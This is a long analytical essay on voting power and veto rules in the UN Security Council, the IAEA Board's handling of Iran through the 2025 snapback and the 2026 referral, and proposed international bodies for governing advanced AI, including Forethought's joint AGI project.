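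The main difficulty with these studies is that countries do not join the Council at random. Research cited in Gould and Rablen's *Reform of the United Nations Security Council* (2017) finds that population, income and the time since a country last served all help predict who wins a seat. Comparing a country with itself over time controls for lasting advantages such as size, but a new government friendly to Washington might both campaign for a seat and receive more aid. In Kuziemko and Werker's data, however, the extra aid arrived when a country was elected and disappeared when it left the Council. Friendships between governments would not normally end on that schedule, so the seat probably attracted much of the money.

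None of these findings shows that a payment changed a vote, and most of the years they cover fall within the Cold War. The money also may not help the country that receives it. *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2010) found that elected members' economies did worse than those of comparable countries, and that their press freedom tended to shrink. Both effects were strongest in non-democracies.

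The United States has a veto, but it needs elected members' votes to pass its drafts. In early 2003 the United States and Britain wanted a resolution authorising the invasion of Iraq, and they lobbied the elected members Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan to reach the required nine votes. They did not get nine votes, and France also threatened a veto. The two governments withdrew the draft and invaded without the resolution.

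Elected members can also spare a permanent member the embarrassment of a veto by not supporting a draft. A draft that gets fewer than nine votes fails, so a permanent member's vote against it does not count as a veto. In December 2014 a draft on Palestinian statehood got eight votes. If Nigeria had supported it instead of abstaining, the United States would have had to veto it. The United States cast no vetoes before 1970, because it could usually keep drafts it disliked from getting enough support.

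The power indices miss this second use of a vote because they only count whether a proposal passes. They make no distinction between a draft that fails with eight votes and one that fails by 14 to 1, though the difference may be worth some aid to the government that wanted it to fail. But $16 million a year is a small sum for the United States. The payments suggest that elected votes are worth something, which fits the Banzhaf figures better than the Shapley-Shubik ones, but they don't show that elected members have much influence over what the Council decides.

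### Three plans for a larger Council

The General Assembly set up a working group on Council reform in 1993, which diplomats called the "Never-ending Working Group". The most serious attempt at reform came in 2005, ahead of a summit for the United Nations' sixtieth anniversary. A panel appointed by Secretary-General Kofi Annan had proposed a Council of 24 but could not agree on a single design, so it offered two. One added six permanent seats without vetoes and three elected seats, while the other added eight renewable four-year seats and one ordinary elected seat. Governments divided along similar lines and produced three rival plans.

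| Plan | New permanent seats | New elected seats | Total members | States with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Four | 6, without a veto at first | 4 | 25 | 5 |
| Uniting for Consensus | 0 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| African Union | 6, with a veto | 5 | 26 | 11 |

Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the Group of Four, wanted permanent seats. Brazil argued in the Assembly that the world no longer matched the realities of power of 1945, according to the United Nations. The group's draft resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Security Council reform* (2005), would have given two permanent seats each to Africa and Asia, and one each to Latin America and Western Europe. It did not name the new members, but gave states a week to put themselves forward. The Assembly would then have elected six of them by secret ballot, each needing the votes of two thirds of all members. Governments would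 have voted on amending the Charter only after that election. The new members would not have used a veto until the Assembly reviewed the matter fifteen years after the amendment took effect.

Each member of the Group of Four had at least one rival that stood to lose status if that member won a permanent seat. Pakistan opposed a seat for India, Italy opposed Germany's, South Korea opposed Japan's, and Argentina and Mexico opposed Brazil's. These rivals formed Uniting for Consensus, whose plan added only elected seats and allowed states to serve consecutive terms. Middle-sized countries that often win elections, such as Italy and Pakistan, could then have sat on the Council much of the time, but the Group of Four would have gained little.

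African states agreed with the Group of Four that the Council needed new permanent seats, but insisted that those seats carry a veto. They opposed the veto in principle, but argued that if some permanent members had one, African members should too. The African Union also wanted to choose its own two candidates. Its plan would have required the existing permanent members to share the veto with six more states.

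The Group of Four's draft had 27 sponsors, including France but no other permanent member and no African state. The United Nations then had 191 members, so an amendment needed 128 votes. Without Africa's 53 members, the plan could have lost only ten of the remaining 138 votes, and it had more than ten organised opponents. The African Union rejected a compromise that summer.

China, which opposed a permanent seat for Japan, also worked against the plan. The United States supported Japan's candidacy but told the Assembly that a vote on any reform plan at that stage would be divisive, as the United Nations' *Twenty-eight more speakers state their positions in General Assembly debate* reports. In August the American ambassador cooperated with China against the Group of Four. The group never put its draft to a vote, and neither did the sponsors of the other two plans.

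### The arithmetic of the Group of Four plan

The Group of Four's draft required 14 votes out of 25. With the five existing vetoes, a winning group would need all five of those states and at least nine of the other twenty. There are 784,626 ways to choose nine or more from twenty, and 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 ways for 25 members to vote yes or no, so the power to act is

784,626 / 33,554,432 = 2.3%.

Hosli and colleagues give 1.84% because they assumed a threshold of 15 votes, which would keep today's three-fifths ratio. The table compares both thresholds with the present Council. The last column shows what would happen if the review gave vetoes to the six new permanent members. Abstentions by permanent members again count as vetoes.

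| | Today: 9 of 15 | 14 of 25 | 15 of 25 | 14 of 25, with eleven vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to act | 2.6% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.05% |
| Banzhaf index: each member with a veto | 16.7% | 14.4% | 12.5% | 9.0% |
| Banzhaf index: each member without a veto | 1.65% | 1.39% | 1.87% | 0.04% |
| Banzhaf index: all members without a veto | 16.5% | 27.8% | 37.5% | 0.6% |

Each elected member would have more power than today if an enlarged Council needed 15 votes to pass a decision, but less if it needed 14. The Group of Four proposed 14, which would have made decisions easier to pass. Although each elected member would have lost power, they would have gained it as a group because there would have been more of them.

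Until the review, the new permanent members' votes would have counted the same as those of elected members, but they would have sat on the Council every year. With today's 193 UN members, 182 states would have competed for the fourteen elected seats, so each would have sat an average of one year in thirteen. Over time, India or Brazil would have had about thirteen times the voting power of an average state without a permanent seat.

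Adding vetoes has a much larger effect. If each state votes by coin toss, five permanent members all support a proposal once in 32 votes, but eleven do so only once in 2,048, or about 0.05% of the time. The proposal would still need enough votes from the other members. If each permanent member instead had a 90% chance of voting yes, as in the earlier example, all five would support a proposal 59% of the time and all eleven 31%. On that assumption, six more vetoes would roughly halve the share of proposals that pass.

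### How two studies rank the plans

Hosli and colleagues calculate that the Group of Four and Uniting for Consensus plans would have almost identical effects on voting power. Both plans have five members with vetoes and twenty without. Their index counts a permanent seat without a veto the same as an elected one, although governments opposed each other for years over that difference.

Gould and Rablen simulated 100,000 years of Council elections to estimate how often each country would sit, and counted abstentions separately from votes against. They scored eleven reform plans on efficiency, meaning how easily the Council can pass a resolution, and on equity. Their equity measure builds on Penrose's square-root rule. A plan scores well if each country's voting power, multiplied by its chance of being on the Council, is proportional to the square root of its population. They gave equal weight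 to a similar measure for regions.

Only one plan improved on the present Council in both equity and ease of making decisions. It would require negative votes from two permanent members to veto a draft. In the model, this raises the chance that a resolution passes from 1% to about 2.2%. Most of the other plans improved equity, mainly by adding members, but made decisions harder. Adding permanent seats without vetoes made equity between countries worse when the Council stayed the same size, because it concentrated power in a few more states.

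In both studies, extra vetoes would make it much harder for the Council to act. But the African plan scored highest on Gould and Rablen's measure of equity, because it combined new vetoes for underrepresented regions with eleven extra seats. In Hosli and colleagues' figures, the same plan looks bad for nearly every state without a veto. Gould and Rablen urge caution about their results, which depend on assuming that the world's citizens vote at random.

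Between 2015 and 2024, permanent members cast 47 vetoes on 37 drafts. Russia and China both vetoed ten of the drafts, and the other 27 drew one veto each. If nobody had voted differently, the two-veto rule would have let those 27 pass, including several drafts on Gaza that the United States opposed and several on Ukraine that Russia opposed. This is an upper limit, because China often abstained when it knew Russia would veto, and it might have voted no if Russia had needed a second vote. A permanent member without a reliable partner would lose the most under such a rule.

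Gould and Rablen also mention a milder change that would let the other fourteen members override a single veto if they all voted yes. It would have overridden both American vetoes on Gaza in 2025 but not Russia's veto on Ukraine in 2022, when three members abstained. Their version would also lower the threshold for passing ordinary resolutions from nine votes to eight.

In an earlier paper, *Equitable Representation in Councils*, Gould and Rablen (2014) found that permanent members are overrepresented mainly because they are always on the Council. They proposed a different bargain, in which those states would get more voting power when they sit but give up the right to sit every year. A permanent member seems unlikely to accept, since it would have no veto in the years it was absent.

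### Negotiations from 2009 to 2026

Since 2009, governments have discussed reform in a General Assembly forum called the Intergovernmental Negotiations. They have considered adding seats, giving more members a veto, limiting the veto and abolishing it, but have not agreed on an amendment.

In the Pact for the Future, adopted at a summit in September 2024, world leaders called the veto a key element of Council reform. They promised to intensify efforts to reach an agreement on its future, "including discussions on limiting its scope and use". The pact did not commit any permanent member to a particular limit. The same month, the United States announced that it supported two permanent seats for African states, but without vetoes. The Group of Four had offered something close to this in 2005, and the African Union had turned it down.

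Security Council Report concluded in March 2026 that the veto was likely to stay in its present form for the foreseeable future. One reason is that every permanent member must ratify an amendment. Hosli and colleagues write that reform has also become harder because the United Nations has grown. If every state voted at random, the chance of a two-thirds majority would be about 1% among the 51 founding members and about two in a million among today's 193.

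The growth in membership probably matters less than that comparison implies, because the Assembly regularly passes resolutions by large majorities, as it did on Ukraine in 2022. Nearly all governments say they want a larger Council, but they disagree about which states should get the new seats. Any state that expects to lose from one plan can support another without appearing to oppose reform.

### The case for and against the veto

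Defenders of the veto say it keeps the great powers in the United Nations and prevents the Council from ordering a war against one of them. All five permanent members have stayed since 1945, through the Cold War and through their own wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The Soviet boycott of 1950 lasted only months. The League of Nations, by contrast, lost Japan, Germany and Italy. Other factors, such as nuclear weapons and reluctance to give up a privileged seat, may also have kept the permanent members in the United Nations.

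The case for the veto is strongest when a resolution would call for force or sanctions against a nuclear power. In 2022, the veto kept the Council from ordering its members to fight Russia. Few would have obeyed such an order, and any that did would have risked a nuclear war.

But many of the draft resolutions vetoed since 1990 did not threaten any permanent member with force. Some dealt with aid deliveries to Syria, for example, and others demanded a ceasefire in Gaza. In 2004 Annan's panel urged permanent members to use the veto only where vital interests were genuinely at stake, but each member would still decide which of its interests were vital.

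The veto rule was the same in the quiet 1990s as in the decade after 2015, but the number of vetoes changed as relations between the great powers changed. Removing the veto, which critics blame for paralysing the Council, would not have restored good relations. Passing a resolution also does not ensure that anyone obeys it. The fighting in Gaza continued after the United States abstained in March 2024 and let the Council demand a ceasefire.

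The veto has not prevented wars either. It lets permanent members block Council action against them, but it does not protect other states from those members. NATO members bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, and the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, both without the Council's authorisation. Russia invaded Ukraine while it held the Council's presidency.

The evidence since 1990 therefore supports a narrower veto than the Charter's, covering force and sanctions but not aid, investigations or calls for a ceasefire. Herbert Evatt sought roughly this rule for the peaceful settlement of disputes in 1945. Adopting it would require the consent of the five permanent members, three of which still use the veto on aid, investigations or ceasefire calls.

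## The IAEA Board and the Security Council acting together: Iran, 2003 to 2026

Russia and China can veto sanctions in the Security Council, but not decisions of the IAEA Board. A state accepts inspections under a safeguards agreement. Under the IAEA Statute, inspectors report a suspected breach of that agreement to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board decides by simple majority whether the state has failed to comply. If it finds that the state has, it must report the state to the Security Council, a step known as referral. The Council can then order sanctions.

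The Board has referred Iran to the Security Council twice, in 2006 and in September 2026. The Council responded to the first referral with sanctions, and in 2015 it agreed on an unusual way to restore them that reversed the effect of the veto. It had not acted on the second referral by mid-November 2026.

### The first referral and the sanctions, 2003 to 2010

In 2003 inspectors visited two Iranian nuclear sites that an opposition group had exposed the year before. They found that Iran had concealed uranium enrichment work, a process that can produce reactor fuel or, if taken further, material for bombs. Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend the work, and the Board put off a finding of non-compliance while the three countries negotiated. Iran resumed part of the work in August 2005. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 countries,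 including Russia and China, abstaining.

The Statute sets no deadline for a referral, so the Western governments had time to win over Russia and China, which had both abstained earlier. In January 2006 the five permanent members of the Council agreed that the Board should refer Iran, but that the Council should wait until March before acting. On 4 February the Board approved the referral by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions, and Russia and China voted in favour.

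Other Board members came under pressure or obtained concessions. India, which held a designated seat, was negotiating the nuclear agreement with the United States that later led to India's exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. The American ambassador in Delhi said publicly that the agreement would probably fail in Congress if India did not vote against Iran, and India voted for the referral. Egypt, an elected member, wanted the resolution to mention the goal of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which would apply to Israel too. The sponsors added the wording, and Egypt voted for the resolution.

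The Council adopted six resolutions over the next four years.

| Resolution | Date | For, against, abstaining | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | July 2006 | 14–1–0 | Required Iran to stop enriching uranium |
| 1737 | December 2006 | 15–0–0 | Restricted nuclear and missile trade and froze assets |
| 1747 | March 2007 | 15–0–0 | Banned Iranian arms exports |
| 1803 | March 2008 | 14–0–1 | Extended the asset freezes and travel restrictions |
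| 1835 | September 2008 | 15–0–0 | Repeated earlier demands |
| 1929 | June 2010 | 12–2–1 | Banned sales of heavy weapons to Iran |

Only elected members voted against any of the six resolutions: Qatar in 2006, and Brazil and Turkey in 2010. Russia and China voted for all six, but only after bargaining over the texts. Resolution 1737, for example, exempted equipment for the type of reactor Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran.

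### How snapback worked

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the Security Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. The American ambassador told the Council that it would cut Iran's centrifuges by two thirds and its enriched uranium by 98%, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). In return, UN sanctions would end once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed steps. The French ambassador credited the agreement to the combination of talks and sanctions. But American and European sanctions on Iran's oil and banks went much further than the Council's, so it is hard to say how much the UN measures contributed.

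The Western powers wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement. Under the ordinary voting rule, Russia or China could have vetoed this. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, avoided the problem by changing the question on which the Council would vote. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*, set out the procedure:

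1. A party to the settlement that thought another had broken its commitments could complain to a commission of the parties. The commission had 15 days to resolve the matter unless its members agreed to take longer, and further steps could follow.
2. If the complaint remained unresolved, that party could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
3. Any Council member could then submit a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody submitted one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
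4. The Council had to vote within 30 days of the notification.
5. Unless the Council adopted the draft, the sanctions in all six earlier resolutions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

Diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto". Suppose France believed that Iran was cheating and Russia disagreed. Russia could veto an ordinary resolution to restore sanctions. Under snapback, the Council voted instead on continuing the relief, so France could veto that resolution and bring the sanctions back without Russia's agreement.

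| What happens in the Council | Ordinary draft to restore sanctions | Snapback draft to keep sanctions lifted |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent member votes no | Sanctions stay lifted | Sanctions return |
| Fewer than nine members vote yes | Sanctions stay lifted | Sanctions return |
| The Council does not vote | Sanctions stay lifted | Sanctions return |
| Nine vote yes and no permanent member votes no | Sanctions return | Sanctions stay lifted |

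On the yes-or-no coin-toss model used earlier, sanctions would return in 2.6% of cases under the ordinary rule and in 97.4% under snapback.

### Why the permanent members accepted it

The United States got a way to restore sanctions without Russian or Chinese consent. Its ambassador, Samantha Power, told the Council that the United States or any other party could start the process if it believed Iran was in violation. Britain and France gained the same power and could use it without American support. The British ambassador said the Council had needed "a novel working method" to keep its oversight of Iran.

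Russia's ambassador praised the clear procedure for lifting sanctions and the "reliable filters" for settling disputes, by which he probably meant the steps before a notification. China's ambassador stressed that all sides had to carry out their commitments even when they disagreed. These speeches only partly explain why two states that guard their vetoes would accept snapback, but the settlement's terms suggest other reasons. Both countries had already voted for every sanction that could return. The settlement protected contracts that companies signed with Iran before a snapback, if the contracts complied with its terms. The procedure would expire after ten years, when the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda.

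Snapback could not be used against a permanent member either. Baruch's plan would have removed the veto over penalties against any state, but Resolution 2231 removed it only for restoring penalties the Council had already approved against Iran, which had no veto.

The United States left the settlement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the settlement's limits the following year. In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a party. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed because the United States had withdrawn, and the Council never voted on the draft that snapback required. Under snapback, Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions, but nobody had the authority to decide whether a state had triggered the procedure properly.

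### The Board's votes and the search for support

The Board kept pressing Iran over traces of uranium at sites Iran had not declared. Western officials suspected the traces came from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, but Iran denied this. The table includes the votes on Iran's first referral for comparison.

| Date | Board decision | For, against, abstaining | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
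| September 2005 | Finding of non-compliance | 22–1–12 | Venezuela |
| February 2006 | Referral | 27–3–5 | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela |
| June 2024 | Censure for lack of cooperation | 20–2–12 | China, Russia |
| June 2025 | Finding of non-compliance | 19–3–11 | Burkina Faso, China, Russia |
| June 2026 | Demand for access and an account of its uranium | 21–3–10 | China, Niger, Russia |
| September 2026 | Referral | 23–3–8 | China, Niger, Russia |

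The June 2024 figures come from The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024), and the June 2025 figures come from MyJoyOnline. Oman Observer's *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026) gives the June 2026 vote, in which Venezuela was not allowed to take part.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the June 2025 finding. All four held designated seats on the Board, as did Russia and China, which voted against it. The Board had 13 designated seats, so at most eleven of the 19 votes in favour came from designated members, and at least eight elected members supported the finding. At least twelve elected members did so in September 2026.

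Governments that wanted to avoid offending either side could abstain without blocking a decision. Even if all eleven abstaining members had voted no in June 2025, the finding would have passed by 19 to 14. To block it, Iran needed to persuade states that intended to vote yes.

There is some public evidence of how it tried. Before a vote on another censure in November 2024, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, phoned his counterparts in Algeria, Bangladesh, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Pakistan and South Africa, according to Iran International's *Iran threatens 'decisive' response against nuclear censure at IAEA* (2024). Most of these states held elected seats, though South Africa held a designated one. All six were still on the Board the following June, when Burkina Faso was the only one of them to vote against the finding. The calls may have persuaded some of the others to abstain, though they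 might have done so anyway.

### The strikes of June 2025

The Board adopted its finding on 12 June 2025, citing Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. Iran replied the same day that it would build a new enrichment plant "in a secure location", as Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reported.

Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel's prime minister said he had ordered preparations months earlier, so the Board's vote probably did not cause the attack. Neither government had the Council's authorisation, and the Council could not have ordered them to stop without American consent.

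The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants but also ended most inspections. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and Iran then suspended cooperation. Before the war, the agency had calculated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90%, and the 2015 settlement had capped enrichment at 3.67%. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, has said this stock could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). Much of it probably survived the strikes, but inspectors could no longer check.

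### How the sanctions returned

Britain, France and Germany could use snapback until it expired in October 2025. They notified the Council on 28 August and offered Iran more time if it resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations.

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, submitted the required draft on 8 September (Security Council Report, 2025). The next day, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a plan for resuming inspections. Russia argued that this showed Iran was meeting the Europeans' demands, but France said Iran had still not taken specific steps, such as disclosing where its enriched uranium was.

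On 19 September, the Council voted on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. It needed nine votes and received four, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia. Nine states voted against it, including Britain, France and the United States, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*).

The elected members could not have changed the result. Even if all ten had joined Russia and China in voting for the draft, giving it twelve votes, a veto by France alone would still have restored the sanctions. Their votes did affect how the decision looked, since six of them voted with the Western powers. Iran's representative praised Guyana for its "courage in resisting pressure", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, but he did not say who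 had applied it.

On 26 September Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 for six months. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that the same four states voted for the proposal and the same nine against. The 30 days ended the following night. The UN reissued its list of sanctioned people and companies on 28 September, according to Iran Watch (2025), and the European Union adopted rules to apply the sanctions.

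### Why Russia and China reject the result

After the vote on 26 September, Russia's representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia and China argue that the three European governments had no right to trigger the procedure because they had broken their commitments under the settlement. These governments had kept some sanctions that they were due to lift in October 2023. Russia and China also blame the United States for causing the crisis by withdrawing from the settlement. In their view, Resolution 2231 expired as planned on 18 October 2025 and permanently ended the UN sanctions.

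Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification from a party that believed Iran had seriously failed to meet its commitments. The resolution's wording supports Britain's reading. Unlike the United States, the three European governments had never left the settlement.

The argument about procedure is less clear. The settlement allowed a notification only after the parties had tried to resolve the complaint through its dispute process. The Europeans had started that process in January 2020, and the parties had extended the time limit indefinitely. It is debatable whether an unresolved complaint from 2020 met the requirement in 2025. No court has ruled on this, and the Council cannot easily settle it because permanent members on both sides could veto a resolution interpreting the rules.

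### Sanctions without enforcement

Snapback prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but Russia and China can still block the work of the committee that oversees them, because it decides by consensus. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) reports that they opposed a US proposal to update the sanctions list and eight candidates for the panel of experts that investigates violations. The committee had held no meetings by June 2026. It had dealt with 13 requests for exemptions from asset freezes, and Russia and China had answered each one by repeating that they did not recognise the committee.

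Russia and China could not stop the Council from discussing Iran, because agenda votes are procedural and cannot be vetoed. The Council adopted its agenda by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, in both March and June 2026. But the expert panel, unlike the committee, had a fixed term and needed renewal, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to renew the panel, according to Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*. The draft had 11 votes in favour.

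The General Assembly debated that veto on 1 October under its 2022 rule. China's delegate blamed the American withdrawal and two rounds of strikes against Iran, while the European Union's delegate defended the panel, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

These vetoes made violations of the sanctions harder to investigate, although the sanctions remained in force for governments that recognise them. The United States accused Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026 in breach of Resolution 1929, according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster. The UN had no expert panel to check the claim.

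Resolution 2231 could have reduced this problem by requiring the restored committee to use "negative consensus", under which a proposal passes unless every member rejects it. Sievers and Daws note that some sanctions committees have used this rule. Under it, Russia and China could not have blocked the candidates or the list by themselves, but they might not have accepted it in 2015.

### The second referral

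The United States and Israel began another war against Iran in February 2026. Iran allowed inspectors to visit the Bushehr reactor but kept them out of other nuclear sites. In June the Board demanded that Iran account for its uranium, and on 9 September it referred Iran to the Security Council, almost fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance. The Board's support for action had risen from 19 votes to 23, but its elected membership had also changed, so the increase may not reflect governments changing their minds.

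Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis. The American representative said the referral was necessary to show that safeguards obligations "are not optional". When the Council met on 27 October, Russia and China voted against the agenda but could not block it, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Grossi asked Iran to give the IAEA access. The Council ordered no new penalties, which Russia and China could have vetoed.

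In a report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes the IAEA's proposal for a gradual return of inspectors. Although a majority of the Board could establish that Iran was not cooperating, it could not get inspectors into the sites.

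### Iran's complaint of bias

Iran says both bodies punish it while protecting the states that attacked it. Its representative told the Council in October 2026 that "the aggressor is shielded with impunity" while the victim is criticised, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*. Iran also objects to the attention its programme gets when Israel has nuclear weapons. It told the IAEA Board that the strikes had made it impossible to reach the damaged sites safely.

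Iran, however, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, so it has obligations that Israel, which never joined, does not have. The Board's June 2025 finding also concerned failures that predated the strikes. Grossi maintains that Iran still has a legal duty to let inspectors verify its material, including at undamaged sites.

This answers the charge that the Board invented the breach, but not the complaint about unequal treatment in the Council. In March 2026 the Council condemned Iran's attacks on its Gulf neighbours and Jordan by 13 votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. A Russian draft that asked all sides to stop fighting got only four votes, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The United States voted against the draft and could have vetoed it if it had received more support.

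Iran now ties the return of inspectors to this complaint. It told the IAEA that inspections could not resume until the American military threat had ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The agency has no power to end that threat, and the United States can veto any attempt by the Council to do so.

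## Proposed and existing international AI bodies, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers and AI companies have proposed international bodies that would inspect AI developers, control sales of advanced chips or build the most powerful systems jointly. The bodies governments have set up so far can publish reports, hold meetings and share technology, but none can inspect a company or stop it from training a system.

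### Agencies modelled on the IAEA

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would inspect and audit the largest projects and could restrict how companies released their systems. Like Baruch in 1946, OpenAI's leaders described the agency's powers but did not say which governments would run it or how they would vote.

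António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also supported an AI agency similar to the IAEA, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). That paper is a draft treaty that would limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. It borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) sorts possible bodies into four types by task. The first would help experts agree on the risks, and the second would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance. The third would give more countries access to the best systems, and the fourth would bring leading researchers together to work on safety. A body's task affects how much it depends on powerful states. Inspectors would need the American government's approval to enter an American company's data centre, whereas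 experts don't need it to write a report.

Two other proposals would use trade restrictions as the penalty. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) suggests an organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, by checking whether each government regulated AI to an agreed standard. Members would restrict trade in chips and AI products with countries that failed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national rules. States without the agency's certificate could not import advanced chips.

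Under either plan, the most important vote would be the one on certificates. If a board of fifteen states decided by a two-thirds majority, a country would need ten votes to get its chips, and any six members could block it, including members whose companies compete with that country's. The states that make the chips would also have power outside the voting rules. If the board certified a country but the United States still refused to sell to it, the board could do little, just as the Nuclear Suppliers Group cannot force a member to export a reactor.

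The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. The drafters say its numerical limits are guesses that need more study. They expect governments to settle many details outside the treaty, as the IAEA and each country did for nuclear inspections. Those later decisions would be very important because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. A fixed limit would soon be too loose, and whoever could revise it would largely control what companies may build.

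Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, looked for lessons in five security arrangements: the IAEA, the chemical weapons body, the Biological Weapons Convention, the START nuclear treaties and the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports. They treat the balance of power between states as a question that designers of an AI agreement must settle. The five arrangements divide power very differently. For example, the IAEA has a board of 35 states, while START involved only two governments, and both had to consent to every change.

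### Forethought's plan for a joint project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes the membership and voting shares that its earlier work on Intelsat left to later research. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Member governments would pay one or more companies to build it and agree not to train models above a certain size elsewhere without the project's approval. Baruch's authority would have had a similar monopoly over dangerous nuclear plants, but this project would start with a small group of allies.

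The nine founders would be Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. Five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the supply of chips. Forethought leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, to improve the chance that China joins. China could become an ordinary member but not a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to accept it as one.

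Each country's votes would match its share of the project:

- 52% for the United States
- 15% for the other eight founders together
- 23% for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals
- 10% in reserve for all countries that keep to the project's limits, whether or not they join.

Companies and individuals could own shares but not vote. Countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board. The plan does not divide the 15% among the eight smaller founders. If they split it by the size of their economies, New Zealand, one of the eight, would have about 0.2% and no seat on the board.

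Most decisions would need only a simple majority of the votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds. These include which company builds the system, what rules it must follow, when to release it, which states to exclude, and any amendment to the treaty. In an introduction to the series, Forethought says it wants other countries to have real influence over only a few matters, because this makes the United States more likely to agree and the project less likely to stall.

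### When the United States would need a partner

The two-thirds rule would limit the United States less than it seems to. At first only the founders would have votes, and together they would hold 67 of the 100 shares. The United States would therefore have 52/67 of the votes, or 78%, and could make every major decision by itself. If other countries then bought *c* shares, it would still have two thirds of the votes as long as

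52 / (67 + *c*) ≥ 2/3, which means *c* ≤ 11.

The United States would not need anyone's support until countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 shares on sale. That might never happen if companies bought most of the shares.

| Who has votes | American share of the votes | Shares needed for two thirds | Shares the United States needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine founders | 78% | 44.7 | 0 |
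| Founders, and countries that bought 11 shares | 67% | 52 | 0 |
| Founders, and countries that bought all 23 | 58% | 60 | 8 |
| As above, if the 10 reserved shares also carry votes | 52% | 66.7 | 14.7 |

Forethought does not specify whether the reserved shares carry votes. If they do, and only founders support a proposal, the United States would need 14.7 of the 15 shares that the other eight founders hold to pass it. Any founder with more than a third of a share could then block the proposal, and nearly every founder has that much.

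A second safeguard in Forethought's summary requires two thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions. The United States would need the support of at least five of its eight partners, so any four could block a decision. But the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits this condition, so nothing in its voting rule would restrain the United States in the project's early years. The original Intelsat was stricter, since the United States needed other members' votes for important decisions from the start.

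The United States would have a veto over major decisions in every version, because all the other shareholders together hold only 48%.

Forethought also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States tried to take over the project. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries. The project would encrypt the trained model and split it among the nine founders, six of whom would have to consent to its use. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that shut the data centres down. The plan leaves open whether one country could use a switch alone. If so, New Zealand would have a stronger veto than any in the treaty, though the United States might be able to disable the switches on its own soil.

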